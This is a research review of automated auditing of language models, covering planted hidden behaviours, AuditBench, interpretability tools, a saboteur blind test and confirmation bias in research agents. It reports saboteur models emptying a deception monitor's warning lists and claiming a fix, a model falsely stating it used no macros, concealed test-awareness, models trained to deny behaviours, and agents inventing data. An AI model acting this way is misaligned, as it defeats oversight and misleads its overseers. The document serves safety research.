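Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using a sparse autoencoder could succeed when it was trained on the target's own training data, which included the synthetic documents, but failed when it was trained on text without them. The autoencoder's features seem to have helped mainly by leading the agent to those documents, much as a search engine would. Anthropic later also wrote that the early tools worked by helping the auditor trace the behaviour back to training data.

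### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in May 2026 with a tool that doesn't need the planted documents. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The first, $V$, receives one activation vector $h$ and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, $R$, sees only this description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the error

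$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

A description that captures more of what is in $h$ gives $R$ more information, so training favours informative text. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. It stays readable largely because both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The descriptions still contain many false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the input text. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

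The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model did not know about the published game. In a typical win without training data, the agent first got the target to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. It then ran the autoencoder on the response and found descriptions of the habit as one of the known reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen agents with earlier tools win without training data. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help agents. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

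This result has several qualifications. The new tool began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of the synthetic documents even though nobody showed them to it again. A company auditing its own model could do the same, so this doesn't make the test unrealistic. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer brought up individual biases but never reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool also did little to increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. Finally, the team changed the scoring to give more credit for evidence from internals, which is the kind its own tool supplies. It tuned the new scoring on 22 reports that two of its members had graded by hand, then used it unchanged for all runs.

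Agents won more often when they could search only the target's pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, than when they could search all the data. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later training stages, because they expected misbehaviour to come from there. When limited to the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The new autoencoder did not help agents in this limited setting.

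### The limits of planted behaviours

Anthropic used the same game to develop its investigator agent and to test it. Changes to the agent's instructions may therefore have made it better at this game without making it better at auditing in general. Anthropic took steps against this but acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative. Other researchers can check part of the work, because *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) provides an open version of the target. Testing on a wider range of targets would help more, and in March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours.

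Planted behaviours may also differ from ones that arise by accident. In this game, a small set of documents explained in plain English everything that was wrong with the model, and the auditors could search for them. A goal that a model picked up gradually through reinforcement learning might leave no such documents. Anthropic says auditors can't count on finding such a neat explanation outside its game. The 13% is therefore more useful for comparing agents and tools on the same puzzle than for predicting how often an agent would find a real hidden goal.

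The agents are also imperfect substitutes for human auditors. Some of their failures resemble human ones, but they lose track of long investigations in ways that people don't. A tool that helps an agent only by making up for its poor memory might not help a person, so Anthropic is cautious about applying its findings on tools to human auditors.

### Audits of real models

Anthropic used its agents in the audit of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in 2025. It says that the investigator agent and the red-teaming agent both found notable behaviours in real models. The results in the published assessment came from the red-teaming agent. One was that two copies of Claude Opus 4 that talk to each other for long enough very often begin to express "spiritual bliss". Nobody had planted that behaviour, so an agent can find something unexpected in a real model, but nobody can calculate what share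 of the model's real problems the agent found.

A blind test in January 2026 came closer to measuring this. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. They instructed a model to do damage, recorded its answers, and trained the saboteurs on those answers without the instructions. One saboteur learned from openly destructive examples and the other two from subtler ones. The test also included two harmless models. An automated auditor called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

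Bowman classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so the score alone isn't overwhelming evidence, but the conversations also contained direct evidence. In one, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing service that scanned language models' output for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed. Bowman put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%, compared with less than 50% for each harmless model.

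On its own, Petri flagged only the openly destructive model. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. In an invented example, an auditor scores 2,000 conversations for misbehaviour from 1 to 10. Twenty contain obvious sabotage and score 10, and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.08, too close to 2 to stand out. Bowman found the two subtler saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

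The harmless models made this harder than usual, because they misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs' averages would have stood out next to those of the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was easy in other respects, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A model that merely worked a little worse than it could, or behaved well whenever it suspected a test, would be much harder to catch. Petri also judges models by their behaviour, so the result is little evidence about agents that can read a model's internals.

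Anthropic did use tools that examine a model's internals in its 2026 audits. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an agent's automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one case, a user asked it to do a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. To explain this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers also used a separate method that traces the influence of features on the output, and its results supported this account.

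The same method found signs of reasoning that the models kept out of their answers. In one case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion, so an agent auditing it through conversation alone would have missed it.

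Agents also search records of what released or internal models have already done. In 2026, Anthropic used an agentic search to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan turned up three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

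## Which tools help an auditing agent

Anthropic's auditing game has only one target model, so a tool that helps an agent win might be useless on another model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 target models and tested one investigator agent on all of them with 13 different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that don't use the target's internals. Internals may matter little to an auditor, or the result may depend on the particular agent, tools and targets tested.

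### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the context, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

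Each behaviour has four models, because the team combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The first way to plant a behaviour was to train the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The second was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

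In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the resulting conversation models confessed to their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and the document models on about 51%. The team used an automated system to provoke more confessions and a language model to rewrite them without the admission. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train some models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. After KTO, both kinds of model confessed on at most about 2% of prompts.

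The first KTO models had an accidental quirk as well as the planted one. On average, 11.2% of their training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, so some models learned to finish an answer and then make up the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the agent transcripts that the team scanned. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. This may be why results differ slightly between the blog post and the current paper. For example, the agent with chat alone scored about 37% in the blog post and 35.5% in the paper. The results below come from the paper.

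### One right guess in ten

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. The team tells the agent that someone has planted a behaviour, and instructs it to keep several hypotheses open and to compare each suspected trigger with similar prompts that lack it. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares these with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess captures it. The team ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

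Under this rule, a run can succeed with nine false accusations and one correct one, and the agent doesn't have to say which guess it believes. Suppose each guess were right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The success rate would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

and a $p$ of only 4.3% would be enough to reach the 35.5% that the agent scored with chat alone. Real guesses are not independent, but the calculation shows how little the success rate reveals about the reliability of any single guess.

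The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either. Every target has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it, so it never has to decide whether a model is harmless. The scoring is otherwise strict, since vague guesses don't count and the agent gets no credit for finding a real problem that Llama had before the team changed it.

The same rule applies to all the tools, so it is less of a problem when comparing them. But it may favour a tool that suggests many topics over one that gives strong evidence for a single behaviour.

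### What the white-box tools provide

Two of the five white-box tools steer the target. For every message the agent sends, it gets the normal answer and a steered one, and can look for differences. The steering vector is a difference between two activations at layer 40:

$$v = h(x^+) - h(x^-)$$

For honesty steering, $x^+$ is a conversation in which an assistant admits it was designed to play down parents' concerns, and $x^-$ is the same conversation, except that the assistant denies it. For the other vector, $x^+$ is an answer that starts with words inviting a confession, and $x^-$ is one that starts with a neutral phrase. The team averaged the difference over several pairs.

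The other three tools let the agent read the target's activations, but only on a fixed set of 50 prompts that the agent cannot choose, such as "What are you not allowed to say?"

The logit-lens tool shows the top word predictions from layer 50 at positions where they differ strongly from the model's final prediction. A word that ranks high at layer 50 but doesn't appear in the output might point to the hidden behaviour. The sparse-autoencoder tool lists the labels of the most active layer-50 features at each token. Haiku 4.5 first removes features about punctuation and other low-level matters, then discards positions where the remaining features have no common theme.

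The last tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed the version that AuditBench uses. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder:

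$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Scaling the added vector to the length of $h$ keeps activations from different layers at a comparable strength. A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time, whereas an oracle can take several at once and answer a specific question about them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about a model's system prompt and yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the activations. All the training activations came from ordinary models, but the oracles also worked on fine-tuned ones. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word that it never wrote. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

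An oracle can also get an answer right without revealing anything new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. An auditor could have read the same text directly. This can't fully explain the secret-word result, because the word was not in the text.

In AuditBench, the agent can't ask the oracle its own questions, even though the oracle's main appeal is that it can answer any question. The team asked the oracle the same default question five times for each token and gave the agent those answers.

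### Writing many prompts at once

The most successful tools get text from the target by prefilling the start of its answer, by text completion outside the chat format, or by user sampling, which makes the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The agent can use each with one prompt at a time, or through a helper model that writes 20 or 100 prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The helper is another copy of Haiku 4.5, and the agent can give it a hint about what to explore.

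| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Without the helper, these three ways of sampling did not raise the success rate. The gain came from the number and variety of the helper's prompts. Part of it may also come from how the budget is counted. The limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't include what the tools return, so an agent with a helper can read a hundred answers after writing a single request.

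User sampling was especially good at exposing the models that praise only Anthropic researchers. When the target had to write the user's messages, it often made up users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and noticed the favouritism. Among the SFT models, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the conversation model. It rarely found the behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. The fixed prompts probably never triggered the behaviour, which depends on who the user is.

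### Where white-box tools helped

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the target. The table compares the average success rate with these tools to the rate with chat alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confession with | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | almost none (about 34% either way) |
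| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | KTO | down 3.8 percentage points |

Each group has only 14 models, so random variation between runs could give these differences a standard error of up to about 3.7 points. The two losses could easily be chance. The gain on the first group is nearly twice that standard error, so it is more credible but not certain.

The averages also include honesty steering, a white-box tool that did badly everywhere. On the first group it scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%, which is 11 points above chat alone. A similar calculation for all 56 models gives these four tools between 38% and 39%, slightly more than chat alone and the three text tools without a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues did not build a white-box tool in which a helper chooses the prompts, so the large lead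 of the best text tools is at least as much evidence for the helper as against looking at internals.

Activation oracles and the steering vector for confessions were the best white-box tools. On the first group, each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on average, but sparse autoencoders made a large difference for one model.

This was the document model with SFT that opposes AI regulation. It expresses scepticism when a conversation turns to specific legislation, so an agent that never raises the subject has little chance of noticing. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse-autoencoder tool. Although the fixed prompts only asked the target about itself, the tool showed the agent features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent then questioned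 the target about policy until the target showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

The agent got a topic from the features and then found the evidence through ordinary conversation. Other tools provided the same topic more reliably. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either text completion or prefilling through a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, including the filter for sparse-autoencoder features, on 12 models that included this one. Features can help an agent in this way, but this result may overstate how often they would help on a new model.

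### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce the right evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they first tested each tool without an agent. In one test, Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses, which the team scored by the usual rule. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 saw each piece of output together with the true behaviour and judged whether it would point an auditor in the right direction. A tool passed on a given target if Sonnet judged that at least 10% of its outputs would do so. Tools that performed well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results.

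The tests themselves account for part of this gap. In the second test the judge already knows the answer, so it can pick out a feature about regulation as important, where a real auditor would see only one topic among many. The agent also had more to read. For the three tools that read activations, the tests used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", but the agent received results for 50 prompts and had to find the useful parts. The transcripts are better evidence of what the agents did wrong.

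Agents often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used text completion. On the document models, the agent with this tool found only about 15% of the behaviours that the version with a helper reliably exposed. Agents also wasted prefilling by starting the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway. According to the blog post, agents often called a tool only five to ten times before going back to normal conversation.

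Some tools led agents to make less use of strategies that worked. One configuration gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations that Petri, the automated auditor, had held with the target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents detect some behaviours but made them worse at detecting others. Agents with the summaries detected deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but detected strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

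Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and agents pursued these false leads. The false admissions may come from the contrast used to produce the steering vector. In the honest version of the conversation, the assistant confesses to a harmful purpose, so the vector could represent confessing as much as honesty. Adding it to a model with no such purpose might still produce a confession.

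Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour is to hardcode the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible, and present this as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. But the agents asked the target general questions about puzzles and code, and never gave it an impossible problem with tests. They made a similar mistake with Petri's text summaries, which described a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was exactly the planted behaviour, but the agents reported sycophancy.

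All three failures occurred with text tools as well as white-box ones, so the gap is not specific to tools that read internals.

### Stronger agents and behaviours nobody planted

A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use its tools more often and make better sense of a long list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that agents may depend less on helpers as they improve. AuditBench can't test this, because all its results come from agents that run on the same underlying model.

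*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used much stronger backbones and behaviours that nobody had planted. It collected the behaviours with an automated system called CHIVE, which runs a target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigator agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. The program's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers had the error.

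To test interpretability tools, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They scored it on edits that had changed the behaviour's frequency by either at least 50 percentage points or no more than 15. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, on Gemma or on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

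The tools affected the agent's answers, but misled it about as often as they helped. Their output almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The agent therefore had to guess from hints that were often already visible in the conversation.

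Planted behaviours are easier for such tools because they often leave something in the activations that the prompt doesn't explain. If a model with the secret word "tree" has a conversation that never mentions trees, a description of its activations that includes "tree" stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt, which a capable agent can read for itself.

This is stronger evidence than AuditBench that current tools for reading activations add little to a good agent, but the agent in this test already knew the behaviour and a possible cause, whereas an auditor has to find both. Features about regulation helped Haiku 4.5 because nobody had told it what to look for.

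Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also doubt that the tools are needed to come up with hypotheses. They looked at four published cases where a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the one where Claude ignored a rigged calculator. They found that Opus could guess the same cause each time from a description of the behaviour. This criticism of these examples is fair, but in all four, somebody had already noticed the behaviour.

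The study also excluded steering and activation patching, since using them would nearly amount to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. It covered only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for questions that editing the prompt cannot answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for these harder cases, but they did not test those cases directly.

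### Other tools and other targets

The white-box tools in AuditBench are also more limited than they need to be. An agent that suspects a political bias can't look at the features active during a political conversation, because it can't change the 50 prompts. The sparse autoencoder came from the ordinary version of Llama, so it may have no feature for something that the later training added. Its filter rejects features about the assistant's "communication style", which would probably include signs of flattery or growing enthusiasm. Anthropic found interpretability tools key to winning its earlier game, but in that game the agent could follow a clue back to the training data, which AuditBench doesn't provide.

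None of the tools compares the target with the model from which the team made it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a method that does. It subtracts a weight matrix of the original model from the corresponding matrix of the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

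The method keeps only the largest part, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, to isolate the planted behaviour from the smaller changes that training also made. Activation oracles can make a similar comparison. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on a harmless prompt, and the oracle identified that the fine-tuned model had learned to give risky financial advice. Such comparisons might work well on AuditBench, but they require an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. If the behaviour developed gradually over the main training, there may be no clear version to compare with.

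Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that how researchers train a test model affects what they can conclude about interpretability methods. They propose checking that the model shows the planted behaviour, that it keeps its other abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. In their models with demographic biases in medical reasoning, supervised fine-tuning moved a model further from the original than direct preference optimization did, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method.

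AuditBench's results vary widely for this reason. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with SFT, but only 22.2% on conversation models with KTO. Much of the best text tool's lead also comes from the document models. With a helper, text completion scored 86.6% on document models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar ones when it continues raw text.

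Nobody knows which kind of target most resembles a model with a real hidden problem. If the conversation models with KTO are the closest match, AuditBench gives little reason to prefer any of its tools to chat alone. On these models, nine of the twelve tools scored below chat alone, and the best scored only 2.1 points above it, a difference well within the range of chance.

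## Confirmation bias and premature conclusions

Some of the agents that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had good evidence but still reported the wrong behaviour. Better tools do not fix this, because the mistake lies in how an agent chooses or interprets its experiments, or in when it decides to stop. Confirmation bias means choosing or interpreting experiments so that they support the hypothesis the agent already holds. Premature stopping means reporting a conclusion on too little evidence. Early fixation means pursuing an early lead at the expense of others, sometimes for a very long time.

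An agent can make any of these errors without the others. With the invented neuron that seemed to detect weekdays, an agent could test four hundred sentences that all contain weekdays and never discover that the neuron also fires on other dates. Testing one weekday and one other date would be a better choice of inputs, but two sentences are too few to support a report. Fixation does more damage in an open-ended audit, where an agent may spend hours carefully testing whether a model flatters its users and never look into the behaviour that somebody planted.

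### Five bowties and a necklace

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why experiments can succeed again and again without settling anything. Suppose an agent thinks a vision neuron responds to bowties. The neuron might instead respond to anything worn at the neck. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two hypotheses after a result $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{bowties} \mid E)}{P(\text{neck} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{bowties})}{P(\text{neck})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{bowties})}{P(E \mid \text{neck})}$$

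Under both hypotheses, the neuron responds to a picture of a bowtie with probability, say, 0.9. If the agent generates five such pictures and the neuron responds to all of them, the last factor is $(0.9/0.9)^5 = 1$, so the odds don't change.

A picture of a necklace helps distinguish a neuron that detects bowties from one that detects anything at the neck. The bowtie neuron would respond to it with probability 0.05, and the neck neuron with probability 0.9, so a response shifts the odds 18 to 1 towards the neck. An agent that began 80% sure of bowties (odds of 4 to 1) would then be only 18% sure (4 to 18). If the neuron doesn't respond, the odds shift 9.5 to 1 towards bowties, and the agent becomes 97% sure of them.

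Responses to all five bowtie pictures are $9^5$, or about 59,000, times more likely if the neuron detects bowties than if it responds to one picture in ten at random. The agent therefore has good reason to believe that the neuron has something to do with bowties, but it would be a mistake to treat these responses as evidence for bowties over necklaces and scarves.

GPT-4 made this mistake in the FIND run on road transport. The results from its last batch of words fitted its guess of ground transport, but would have fitted road transport equally well.

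### What agents have done

The MAIA paper's appendix on failures describes a run in which the agent generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the real photographs had. MAIA then wrote a description specific to that picture and ended the run without testing anything else. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is at least as much a case of stopping too early. They also list drawing conclusions from small samples among the mistakes that people still have to catch, but they don't count how often either problem occurs.

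A neuron's highest recorded activation is weak evidence for a narrow description of what it responds to. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all scenes with water, and an agent generates thirty images of such scenes. The measurements vary a little, so one image has to come out highest, and it may happen to be an underwater scene. Generating ten more underwater images and ten of lakes and rivers would soon show that the neuron responds equally to both.

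MAIA's software may have encouraged it to stop experimenting. After the search for real photographs sets an activation threshold, the experiment log includes an instruction to keep experimenting if activations fall below it. That instruction no longer applies once a single picture exceeds the threshold.

Fixation is the main weakness Anthropic reports in its investigator agent, which won the auditing game in 13% of single runs. Even in the published run, which Anthropic counted as a win, the agent formed an early hypothesis and then spent almost a hundred turns listing odd behaviours before looking for their source. Fixation probably doesn't explain all the lost runs, because the agent also loses track of long investigations.

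A forum post, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes a similar narrowing in a Claude model doing machine-learning research. The model had to submit 20 solutions and minimise its error on a held-out test set. Its last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. This is an anecdote from another kind of task, and the model may have been trying to get a lucky score more than defending an idea.

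### A number game from psychology

Such cases don't show how common confirmation bias is. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it in language models with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason tried on people in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes other triples to find the rule. In Wason's study the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but a typical first guess is "numbers that go up by two". Someone who tests that guess with 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 gets a "yes" each time and learns little. Testing 1-2-10, which contradicts the guess, also gets a "yes", and this rules the guess out.

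Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

Jhaveri and colleagues use the same ratio for language models. In game $e$, $I_e$ is the number of tests incompatible with the model's current guess and $C_e$ the number compatible with it:

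$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

Each game has 45 turns, and the model states a guess before every test. A low ratio is not always a sign of bias because, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a test that fits the guess can refute it when the true rule is narrower. SAGE refuted the label about contractions ending in "n't" this way, using "won't" and "don't", which both fit the label. The hidden rules in the number game are mostly broad, so a player usually has to try a test that doesn't fit the current guess to discover that the guess is wrong.

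Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. All eleven combinations chose tests that fitted their guess more often than tests that didn't. The researchers then repeated the game with two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the player takes a property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. In Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules, one for the triples that belong and one for those that don't, and gets two neutral names as answers instead of "yes" and "no".

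The table gives the share of 80 games in which each model, in thinking mode, found the rule.

| Model | I:C, original prompt | Found, original prompt | Found, Think-in-Opposites | Found, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
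| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

A ratio of 0.14 means only about one test in eight could contradict the guess. In thinking mode, average success across the six models and both instructions rose from 42% to 56%, which is the improvement the paper's abstract reports. Without thinking, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules, but the ratio explains only part of the difference. In thinking mode, the three Qwen3 models found more rules even though their ratios fell (from 0.72 to 0.19 for the 14B model), so longer reasoning improved their results without making their tests more critical. QwQ-32B gained nine points with Think-in-Opposites while its ratio barely changed (0.36 to 0.37), so the instruction may also help in other ways, or the gain may be partly luck.

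The instruction also helped on a different puzzle, in which the player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. Average success rose from 52% to 62% for the five models tested in thinking mode and did not change for the four tested without it.

Training can replace some of the prompting. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on tests the models had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then gave them the ordinary prompt. The models did about as well on the number game as they had with the instruction. They also improved on the object puzzle, but by less than with the instruction. The smaller model also became better at correcting itself in mathematics. When told that its answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before fine-tuning. The larger model showed no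 clear gain.

It is less clear whether newer models behave the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the newest model in the study and far from the strongest available now. It had the highest ratio of the six in the table and gained the least from the instructions. This suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve, but the evidence comes from only one model. Agents built on later models still accept wrong conclusions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE misdescribed the attention head that computes a running fraction, and the agents in AuditBench, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes "fail to convert evidence into correct hypotheses". Neither study measured confirmation bias separately from other mistakes, so these cases don't show whether it has become rarer.

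### Optimistic readings

The number game returns a plain "yes" or "no", which is hard to misread, but the results of real experiments are often less clear. Bissell, Byun and Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire describe several months of work with such agents in *You and Your Research Agent*. Their agent, Scribe, runs experiments in a notebook that mixes code, results and commentary. Its successes include finding a feature in a genomics model that Goodfire's researchers had already reported. But the three write that their agents are "biased toward optimism", and they divide this bias into three habits.

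One failure has been called shortcutting. For instance, an agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent data and plot the trend it expected to see. Another is a form of p-hacking, or selective reporting. An agent might highlight the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, or describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Guessing by coin toss also scores about 0.5 when half the cases are positive.

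Goodfire calls the last habit "eureka"-ing, which means mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. A bug may make a program report 100% accuracy, and the agent accepts the figure. A person with some experience would look for a bug first, because real results are rarely that good.

Emphasising the one input in a hundred that supports a hypothesis is confirmation bias, but inventing data is a different failure, because the agent hasn't run the experiment. Goodfire's explanation, which covers both, is that research has no equivalent of the test suite a coding agent can run until its tests pass. The agent therefore has to judge when to accept a negative result and when to distrust a positive one.

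Goodfire's remedy is a second model that criticises the first. The critic can review the finished experiment, monitor it as it runs and interrupt attempted shortcuts, or answer a researcher's questions separately. In one case, GPT-5 read a session record and found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's code. Goodfire doesn't report error rates with and without critics, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The company also expects many of the bad habits to disappear as models improve, but it doesn't test this prediction.

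### Blind descriptions and rival hypotheses

To limit confirmation bias, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA a tool that describes images using a fresh copy of GPT-4V that isn't given the agent's hypotheses. An agent testing a hypothesis about bowties may mistake a blurred collar for a bowtie, but the hypothesis can't influence a copy that never received it.

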